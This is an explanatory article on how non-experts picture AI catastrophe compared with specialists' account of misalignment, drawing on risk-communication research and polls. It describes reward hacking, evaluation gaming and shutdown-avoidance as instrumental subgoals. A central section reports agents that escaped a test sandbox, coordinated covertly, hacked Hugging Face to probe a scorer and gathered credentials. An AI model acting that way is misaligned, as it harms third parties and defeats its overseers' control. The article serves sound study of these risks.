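# How non-experts picture AI and how it could become dangerous

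## What a mental model is, and how researchers think AI could become dangerous

Lay beliefs about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are non-experts' ideas about what AI systems are and how they could do great harm. Some people picture robots from films, or a machine that becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Others feel sure that someone could always switch an AI system off, or reason that a program can only do what a programmer wrote into it. These beliefs only partly match how researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, explain the danger.

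Each of these pictures is a mental model, which is a person's idea of how something works. People use mental models to explain what a thing does and to predict what it will do next. They rarely write these models down, and many would deny having one. A person can also rely on a wrong model for years and still get good results.

### The thermostat as a tap

Home heating is the standard example. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories of how the device works, which he calls the feedback theory and the valve theory. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat flow. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially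 correct. The valve theory is wrong because the furnace runs at one constant rate and the dial only determines when it stops.

The mistake is common. Kempton estimated, from small samples rather than a national survey, that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. One sample came from a Welsh study of 38 new houses, in which 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full.

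The valve theory usually leads to good decisions. People who hold it expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. They turn the dial up in cold weather, which helps in many houses because the draughty rooms cool first. They also tend to see that turning the heat down at night saves energy. One woman told Kempton that her husband had used the feedback theory to reach the opposite conclusion, which is false.

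The valve theory leads people to make predictable mistakes. Someone who comes home to a cold house turns the dial well past the temperature they want, but the furnace runs no harder than it would have anyway. Overshooting may make them comfortable a little sooner, since the walls are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature, but if they forget to turn the dial back, the house overheats and wastes fuel. People who hold the theory also adjust the dial often. In one New Jersey house with an automatic recorder, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the family was likely to be awake, as people would if they thought they had to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Kempton could not interview that family, and he concedes that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

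Correcting such a model is harder than correcting a fact. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of the valve theory. Kempton thinks they failed because they passed on a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, which already worked for the spouse and which the spouse did not know they had. Another informant worked out part of the feedback theory during the interview, but said seven months later that he had probably gone back to his old habits.

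The comparison with AI is imperfect because an engineer can open a thermostat to see how it works, but nobody can inspect a catastrophe that has not happened. The specialists' account of AI risk, which serves as the standard for comparison, is therefore open to dispute.

### How an AI system could come to pursue the wrong thing

That account centres on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The argument that misalignment could end very badly rests on four claims.

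1. Developers train an AI system's behaviour and do not write it line by line. Conventional software follows instructions that somebody typed. The models behind chatbots come out of an automatic process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, observe that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results.

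2. The goal a system learns may differ from the one its developers had in mind. Sometimes they reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, and no better at producing correct answers. In other cases the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an agent in a game to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. As long as the coin stayed put, both goals produced the same behaviour, and watching the agent succeed would not have told anyone which one it had learned.

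3. A capable system may seek instrumental subgoals. An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any goal, such as money, access to computers or staying switched on, which a system may therefore seek without valuing it for itself. A system cannot finish its work after someone shuts it down. A good enough planner thus has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever the work happens to be.

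4. People may fail to notice the problem, or fail to correct it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. How much damage follows depends on where people have put the system and what they allow it to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer openings than a system with access to cloud computing. The outcome that worries researchers most is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

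None of these claims requires AI to have consciousness, meaning subjective experience, or malice. The argument does require agency, the capacity to plan and act towards a goal, but agency does not by definition involve experience. Kempton noticed that people with the feedback theory talked about the thermostat "feeling" that the room was too cold, as if a little person sat inside with a switch. People can use this image to predict what the thermostat will do rather well, though it needs no feelings to behave that way. Researchers likewise use verbs such as "seek" and "try" to summarise a pattern in an AI's behaviour.

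Specialists' vocabulary can obscure this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as harm that the AI system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent, and its diagram labels such a system an adversary. A newcomer could easily take that for the hostile machine of the films. But the paper uses "know" very broadly. According to a footnote, the word covers a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and also cases where training has led the model to believe that some harmful action is good.

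### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 illustrates the four claims outside a game. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

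OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight in the test, and they looked for ways to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained a solution, but it did not, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

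OpenAI instead names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research who summarised the joint findings, reports that the most common reason for joining in, according to the agents' reasoning, was to learn about the scorer, and that finding solutions to particular tasks was among the other reasons. The independent inquiry is probably more trustworthy on motive, but it had limitations. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, and their number and length led it to rely heavily on AI tools to read them, which it calls often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact non-public material.

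METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. The rest closely matches the researchers' account. The agents pursued a passing mark, when OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is about as plain an example of instrumental subgoals as anyone has recorded outside a laboratory exercise designed to produce them.

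People also missed their chances to step in. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the break-in. It had tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests.

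Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; they were trying to trick the scorer. But METR found passages in which agents described the attack as outside their task and unethical, and then joined it because it would help the group, though a few agents declined. Agents could break rules without hating people, and some did so even though they could state the rule they were breaking.

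The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", did not amount to loss of control as defined above. People were slow to see what was happening, but once they understood it, they were able to start shutting the tests down.

### Misalignment, misuse and accident

The July attack on Hugging Face counts as misalignment because nobody had asked for it and the agents noted in their own reasoning that it was out of bounds. If a criminal had told an AI system to attack Hugging Face, it would have been misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as their instrument. If an agent had knocked out a server through a clumsy request, with nothing to indicate that harm would follow, it would have been an accident. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by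 overloading it.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. To prevent misuse, developers try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to help a great deal against accidents. To address misalignment, developers need to change what the system pursues, and contain it where that fails. Real cases can mix these causes, and Shah and colleagues add another group of harms, which arise when many people, organisations and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

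Progress against one danger can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned future AI agents with general intelligence would pose a risk of catastrophe, and that well-aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that this is avoidable in principle. Someone who fears only what bad people will do with AI therefore shares a concern with specialists, but making AI systems do what their users want would not address that concern.

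Specialists disagree about how likely any of this is to end in catastrophe. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence could not settle whether their abilities and tendencies would develop into one. The July break-in somewhat weakens the first judgement, since it showed that agents could get past technical barriers when nobody was watching closely, but it does much less to weaken the second. Researchers still don't know whether more capable systems would pursue resources and their own continued operation across many settings, or whether human oversight would keep up with them.

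## Comparing the public's picture of AI with that of experts

Kempton could call the valve theory wrong because heating engineers agree about how a thermostat works. Judging lay beliefs about AI in the same way requires a written account of how specialists think a catastrophe could happen, and a way to learn what non-experts think without suggesting answers to them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure for this about three decades ago, which they called the mental models approach to risk communication, and applied it to hazards such as radon and HIV.

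### The mental models approach

*Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman, 2001) is a do-it-yourself guide to the procedure for people who have to explain risks to the public. In the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, they complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around a committee for approval, without checking what readers already believe. They want a message to cover what people need to know and don't know yet, which means finding out both.

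Researchers first ask the intended audience about their goals and options, because what people need to know depends on what they could do about the problem. They then draw an influence diagram, in which boxes stand for the factors that affect a risk. An arrow between two boxes means that knowing one factor should change your prediction of the other. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) gives the example of a person's age and the chance of severe COVID-19. The finished diagram is the expert model, the specialists' account of the causes, events and safeguards that determine the risk.

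The next step is to interview people, starting with an open-ended question, which they answer in their own words. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, advise interviewers to follow up with prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?" and to save specific questions until the person has nothing more to say, because a specific question can teach people something and so hide what they believed before. When interviewers asked people what they had heard about smart electricity meters, many expected a device that would report on each appliance and suggest ways to save. If the interviewers had first explained that utilities wanted the meters to charge more at peak hours, they would never have heard about those hopes.

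Interviewers also have to resist correcting people. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found that this is especially hard for specialists in the subject, and suggest that experienced interviewers from outside it may do better. They advise against focus groups for this purpose because people tend to keep quiet about beliefs that others in the group don't share. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to identify the most common beliefs, but far too few to show how common each one is.

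Two people then code every transcript independently. For each factor in the expert model, they record whether the interviewee mentioned it, left it out or seems to have misunderstood it. They add new codes for anything the interviewee raised that the experts had not considered.

To measure how common each belief is, the researchers write a questionnaire for a larger sample. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple choice, because the options can give the answer away. They also ask respondents how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%, since both confident mistakes and unsure correct answers need attention. In a study of HIV, a few interviewees had misunderstood how to use condoms. The questionnaire showed that the same mistakes were common even among people who knew a lot about the disease, and that people who made them were more likely to have unsafe sex.

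Researchers write the message only after these steps. Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, unexpectedly showed that people thought it would contaminate a home for years, as toxic waste does to a dump, when the problem is easy to fix. Someone who thinks the contamination will last has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet that dwells on the danger could make matters worse. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three radon brochures by having readers think aloud, solve problems and take a true-or-false test that let them express doubt.

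Learning the facts does not always change what people do, but in at least one case the method seems to have changed behaviour too. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe a DVD for teenage girls, based on interviews and surveys, that increased both abstinence and condom use and reduced the chance of catching a sexually transmitted infection over the following six months.

### Climate change and the ozone hole

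In the best-known finding from this line of work, people were worried about a real danger but wrong about its cause. In the early 1990s, interviewers asked Americans simply to "tell us about climate change". *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change* (Bostrom et al., 1994) reports that respondents generally thought global warming was bad and highly likely, and many believed it had already begun. But they tended to confuse it with the thinning of the ozone layer, a separate problem. They mentioned the ozone hole, aerosol cans and carbon dioxide as causes, but rarely energy use.

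These people already thought warming was serious, so a campaign to convince them of that would have taught them nothing. They didn't know how warming was linked to energy, so a sensible person could conclude that giving up spray cans would help. Fear of AI can be misdirected in a similar way. Someone who expects danger only from robots with guns might support a ban on armed robots but see no reason to worry about software that has access to a company's servers.

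The confusion faded in some groups and persisted in others. Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Now what do people know about global climate change?*, gave a 1992 questionnaire from Pittsburgh to a similarly well-educated sample in 2009, and this time respondents rarely mentioned ozone as a cause. Yet *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010), which reported a national study by Yale researchers, found that large majorities of Americans still believed that the ozone hole and aerosol cans cause global warming. The 2009 respondents had more education than the average American, which probably explains part of the difference. The wording of the questions may explain some of the rest, because people will agree that something is a cause when a question names it, even if they would never have mentioned it themselves.

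### A worked example for AI catastrophe

Researchers could apply the same procedure to AI. The small diagram below turns the specialists' account of misalignment into eight factors. A diagram for a real study would need a panel of specialists and would be much larger.

| Factor | Arrows lead to |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Training: developers reward outputs that score well | 2 |
| 2. Goal: the system learns an aim that its developers did not intend | 4 |
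| 3. Capability: how well the system can plan and act | 4, 5 |
| 4. Instrumental subgoals: the system seeks resources or tries to stay switched on | 7, 8 |
| 5. Detection: whether people notice the problem in time | 7 |
| 6. Access: the computers, money and machinery that people let the system use | 4, 8 |
| 7. Correction: whether people can still change or stop the system | 8 |
| 8. Catastrophe: harm on a very large scale | (outcome) |

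The arrow runs from capability to detection because a more capable system may be better at telling a test from real use. Loss of control means that factor 7 fails.

Now suppose that an interviewer asks a woman how AI could do great harm. Her answer is invented:

> Well, they keep making it smarter, don't they, and one day it wakes up. Then it looks at us and thinks, what do I need them for? By that time everything runs on it, the banks, the electric, so it can just shut the lot off. I mean, somebody would notice. They'd pull the plug. Unless it's the army, because they wouldn't turn theirs off if the other side still had one.

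A coder would mark capability, access and catastrophe as present, and training and instrumental subgoals as absent. Instrumental subgoals are absent because the AI she describes cuts off the electricity to get rid of people, which doesn't help it with any other task. She mentions detection and correction but treats both as nearly certain, and she sees no connection between how capable the system is and how easily people could notice or stop it. The coder would therefore mark these two factors as present but the arrows leading to them as absent.

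Factor 2 is harder to code. The woman describes an AI that wants something its makers never intended, so one coder might mark the unintended goal as present. Another might mark it as wrong, because she says the AI changed by waking up, whereas in the specialists' account the goal comes from training and the system need not be conscious. Both readings are reasonable, and the coders could settle it by recording the goal as present and adding a separate code for consciousness as its cause. If they had disagreed about two of the eight factors, their agreement would be 75%. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom regard 70% as relatively good for a complex scheme, though researchers would calculate agreement over many transcripts and correct for chance.

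Her remark about the army does not fit any of the eight factors in the diagram. Rivalry could lead people to keep a dangerous system running even when they are able to stop it. The coders would create a new code for the remark, and the researchers would take it back to the specialists, who might well add a ninth factor with an arrow to correction.

After a dozen such interviews, the researchers could write statements for a questionnaire, such as "An AI system would have to become conscious before it could resist being switched off." Someone who is 95% sure it is true needs a different explanation from someone who is guessing. People who read a false statement several times may later remember it as true, so Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest giving respondents feedback before they leave.

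The woman in the example already thinks AI might be dangerous, but she does not know how a system could become dangerous without becoming conscious, or why it might be hard to shut down.

### The nearest studies of AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from about 1,100 members of the German public, roughly representative of the population, with those of 119 academics who work on AI. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years. They used six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, risk to society, usefulness and whether the development would be good or bad. The researchers converted the average ratings to a range from −100 to +100 and set aside those for risk to society, which closely tracked those for personal risk.

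Across all the statements, the experts thought the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Most of these differences were statistically small, and the two groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely. Some of the widest gaps were on the statements closest to catastrophe. The table gives the average likelihood ratings, on a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen").

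| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |

The public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control, while the experts leaned the other way. Both groups leaned towards "will not happen" on the destruction of humanity, the experts far more firmly. These results support only cautious conclusions. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 will have rated any given one. The experts came from the researchers' own networks and from published email addresses, most of them worked in Germany, and 11 claimed no more than basic knowledge of AI. The public's averages also stayed closer to the middle of the scale on nearly everything, so its average of −19.8 for the destruction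 of humanity may reflect caution about extreme answers as much as fear.

Other ratings are odd. The public rated the destruction of humanity as less bad (−43.4) than AI supervising people's private lives (−50.6). Hardly anyone can believe that, and a more likely explanation is that people answered quickly, since half of the public sample finished the whole survey, including its 75 ratings, in under ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured emotional reactions more than careful thought, and that they did not record the motives behind the ratings. Two people could have given the same answer about AI escaping control, even if one expected it to become conscious and the other expected companies to be too greedy to stop it.

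*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports semi-structured interviews with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups repeatedly raised ethics and what separates humans from other intelligent things, and they expressed similar views in slightly different words. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, participants widely supported human oversight where the stakes are high, as in healthcare, and AI's inability to match human empathy made it harder for them to trust it.

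Interviewers found that experts and the public were similar, while Brauner and colleagues found a gap between them. Both findings can be right, because people can describe AI in much the same terms and still disagree about how likely or risky a particular development is. The studies also covered different countries and different experts, and 45 interviews cannot establish how common any belief is in either group.

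Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, are closer to the Carnegie Mellon approach in what they compare, which is how the public and the technology's developers see the risks and benefits of AI in autonomous vehicles in Singapore. Autonomous vehicles are an easier case than catastrophe because engineers can examine a driverless car after it crashes.

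None of these studies compares lay accounts of AI catastrophe with an expert diagram of it, so we can't use them to identify which of the eight factors people usually miss. Evidence on particular beliefs has to come from research with other designs.

### Whose model is the standard?

For some risks, it is easy to find an expert account to compare with the public's views. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* took its account from the web pages of Norway's public health institute in early 2021, coded interviews with the public against it, and added codes for whatever the pages did not cover. There is no comparable authority on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is perhaps the closest, but it leaves open how likely a loss of control is. One could object that comparing "the public" with "the experts" treats one group of experts' opinion as fact.

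Surveys of AI researchers partly support this objection. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, who coded most of the answers, reports that 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% incorrect or inappropriate use and 8.8% misinformation. Only 4.0% named alignment and control, and 3.4% existential risk, each less than the 5.4% who worried that the public misunderstands AI. On these figures, a member of the public who worries about criminals using chatbots is closer to the typical researcher than one who focuses on instrumental subgoals.

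But the question asked for people's greatest worry, and someone can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fake news. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts that asked directly about the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Of the thousands of authors surveyed from a leading machine-learning conference, roughly 40% put that chance above 10%. It seems that few researchers volunteer catastrophe as their main concern but many give it a substantial probability when asked, so neither figure alone represents expert opinion.

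Field ran his own survey to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 51% that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Safety researchers rejected that last statement almost unanimously, with an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for academics.

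Field thinks unfamiliarity is part of the reason. In his table, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the theory behind instrumental subgoals. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with the table.) The least concerned respondents also knew the least about such concepts. Understanding the argument could make people worry, but it is equally possible that people who already worry go and read about it. Field recruited most of his safety researchers, of whom there were about ten, through a fellowship in which they had chosen to work on the subject. His response rate was 10%, so his percentages are a rough guide at best. Both his survey and the London one predate the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds about what AI agents do when unsupervised.

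Experts have long disagreed about risks, and not always out of ignorance. Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), points out that some experts judge a risk by its worst outcome and others by the average loss they expect. Their judgments also vary with discipline and employer. In one study she cites, life scientists thought nuclear power riskier than other scientists did, and scientists at universities thought it riskier than those who worked as business consultants. She objects to calling experts' assessments "real" risk and everyone else's "perceived" risk, because the labels imply that the public is mistaken. She still defends expertise, partly because experts know how often things go wrong and by what mechanism. For AI catastrophe, experts have no record of how often it happens, only arguments about the mechanism and evidence from smaller failures.

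A good reply to the objection is that a diagram can include a disputed link without settling the dispute. An arrow from capability to instrumental subgoals does not show how strong the influence is, and the researchers could use a dashed line to mark the disagreement. In Field's sample, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both that view and the view that people overstate those risks. Such experts may accept most of the arrows but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

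Dashed lines would change how researchers code an interview. The woman who was sure that somebody would pull the plug agrees with about a third of Field's experts, so marking her wrong would be unfair. The coder should note that she has taken one side of a dispute, and whether she knows there is another. A person who thinks that programmers type out a chatbot's behaviour line by line can fairly be marked wrong, because that is a mistake about how existing systems work rather than a prediction.

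The method also allows researchers to correct the experts' diagram. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya, where farmers had rejected a chemical dip that would have made poultry carcasses safer to eat. The experts hadn't known that customers avoided disinfected carcasses because they feared the chemical. When interviews reveal a gap like this, the researchers add the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, bring in other specialists.

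Dashed lines can show doubt about the arrows, but somebody still has to choose the boxes. A researcher who regards AI as ordinary technology would fill a diagram with criminals, careless managers and lost jobs, and might leave out instrumental subgoals. People's decisions are also less clear than with radon, where a householder can test the air and fix the house. A member of the public can do little about a misaligned AI except vote, support or oppose regulation, and choose which products to use. In *The Limits of Science Communication?*, a reader who replied to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff doubted that conventional risk communication would be enough for issues such as climate change, where the solutions have to address whole systems, and AI may well be another such issue.

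Comparing people's views with the eight factors is easier to defend if the aim is only to find out whether they know how specialists think misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and where their own picture differs. Researchers cannot use the factors to decide how worried people should be, because someone could understand the specialists' account fully and still think catastrophe very unlikely, as many AI researchers do.

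## How people say AI could end humanity, and why some say it could not

Most Americans now say that AI might threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could do so, while 25% had little or no concern. In mid-September, Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

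The results of these polls differ less than their headline figures of 73%, 63% and 33% suggest. Counting only the stronger answers, 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk at least significant, and 33% thought it high. So roughly a third of Americans, or slightly more, seem to take the possibility very seriously, and about as many again report some worry.

People answered these polls after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, called for slower progress. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, before the break-in, 27% already said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

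Only 6% of the same voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, which leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. Those who left it off may still care about AI but put two other issues first. Some people may also feel that worrying is useless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The AP's report, carried by Boston 25 News, covered a late September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

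### People using AI, or AI acting alone

More Americans worry about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI doing so on its own. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity." Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, ranks the two worries in the same order. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. The article gives no percentages. Since a majority holds each worry, many of the 52% in the Quinnipiac poll must also fear autonomous AI, but fear it less.

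AI researchers in the London survey ranked the two worries in the same order, so it would be unfair to call this ranking a lay mistake. The choice is also hard to interpret, because "harm to humanity" might mean an engineered plague to one person and a flood of scams to another. Brian O'Neill, the computer scientist who commented on the results for Quinnipiac, described the majority as worried about people using AI "to do harm to others", which includes many harms short of catastrophe.

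The 52% who chose misuse could also include people with quite different reasons. One person might think that AI systems could act against their makers' wishes, but that criminals and governments are the more urgent problem, which is close to what many specialists think. Another might think that a machine cannot act for itself at all, so any harm must come from whoever is using it. This view leaves out misalignment, so someone who held it would see no reason to test whether an AI system resists correction.

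Real events do not always fit either option. At Hugging Face, the agents acted on their own, but human mistakes helped make the attack possible.

### Hacking, jobs, dependence and war

ABC News and its partners asked adults about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. The table gives the share who called each one a "high risk".

| Possible consequence | "High risk" |
| --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
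| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking may have come first because of the summer's news, though the poll cannot confirm that. Specialists worry about hacking partly because a system that can break into computers can gain access nobody gave it, and so become harder to correct. Someone worried about a stolen bank password would give the same answer for a different reason. The item also doesn't specify who, if anyone, directed the AI to hack.

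The fear of losing the ability to decide without AI resembles the fear of losing control of it, except that people could still correct or stop the system but would no longer have the skill or inclination to manage without it. Dependence can lead to loss of control, since people who rely on a system to run the banks will hesitate to turn it off even when they suspect a fault. Some people who worry about dependence have lesser harms in mind. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI "can make people lazy" and could weaken personal connections, but said nothing about the end of humanity. Worry about dependence is more common among people under 50, of whom 67% saw a high risk.

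Economic fears are just as hard to connect to catastrophe. Theusch, the truck driver, named job losses as his main concern and imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Some people may expect mass unemployment to end in collapse and violence, while others may only expect to lose their jobs. ABC's poll listed unemployment and extinction as separate items, so it cannot show how many people think one would cause the other.

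YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to select up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was the most common choice at 55%, and 16% selected "Robots / artificial intelligence". Someone who expects an AI system to launch nuclear missiles could reasonably select either answer or both, and someone who expects a criminal to design a virus with a chatbot's help might select only "A pandemic". The 16% may therefore leave out people who think AI would play a part in the disaster but selected only the weapon.

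### What changes when the question names AI

Far fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the danger themselves. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to "list three things" they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering examples (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). After weighting the answers to match the adult population, they estimated that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. They estimated that 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, using the same kind of question, found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

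The figure is higher when people choose from a list. When YouGov let Britons choose up to three causes in 2023, about 17% picked robots or AI. Elsey and Moss point out that most of YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only two causes, while nearly all of theirs gave three. That should have made YouGov's percentages lower than theirs. It did for climate change (38% against 58%), but YouGov's percentage for AI was higher.

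They offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer.

Part of the gap may come from how answers were sorted. Elsey and Moss counted answers that mentioned only "technology" separately from those that mentioned AI or robots, and some of the people who wrote "technology" would presumably have ticked the AI box on YouGov's list. People also picked nuclear war from the list more often than they named it in their own words (55% against 42%), probably because many wrote "war" without saying which kind. But the gap for AI is large in relative terms, and sorting is unlikely to explain all of it.

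Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elsey and Moss work, had already looked for signs of self-censorship. In Rethink Priorities (2023), a poll of 2,444 US adults, an estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The researchers also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought so, on the theory that someone embarrassed to admit a belief may still say honestly how common they think it is. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%. Both are above 9%, but this is only weak evidence that some people were hiding their view out of embarrassment, because people may just overestimate how worried others are.

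YouGov found a clearer effect of naming causes in April 2023. It first asked 1,000 adult US citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without suggesting how that might happen, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes. The most common concerns were nuclear weapons and a world war (66% each), followed by a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) and AI (46%). Fewer people were concerned about an act of God, an asteroid, a worldwide inability to have children or an alien invasion.

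These answers can't all be consistent if concern means thinking something likely. AI ending humanity is one way for humanity to end, so a person should be at least as concerned about humanity ending by any cause as about AI ending it. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. For AI alone the gap is three points, which is within the poll's margin of error. But 83% of respondents were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, including many who minutes earlier had expressed little concern about humanity ending.

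This is likely because a general question leaves people to imagine the danger themselves. Asked about "the end of the human race", a person may think of and feel nothing in particular, while "nuclear weapons" brings to mind a picture and decades of news. The word "concerned" may also contribute. Rethink Priorities notes that a person could use it to mean that something is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone may rate nuclear weapons as a concern because nuclear war is horrifying, without believing that it would kill everyone.

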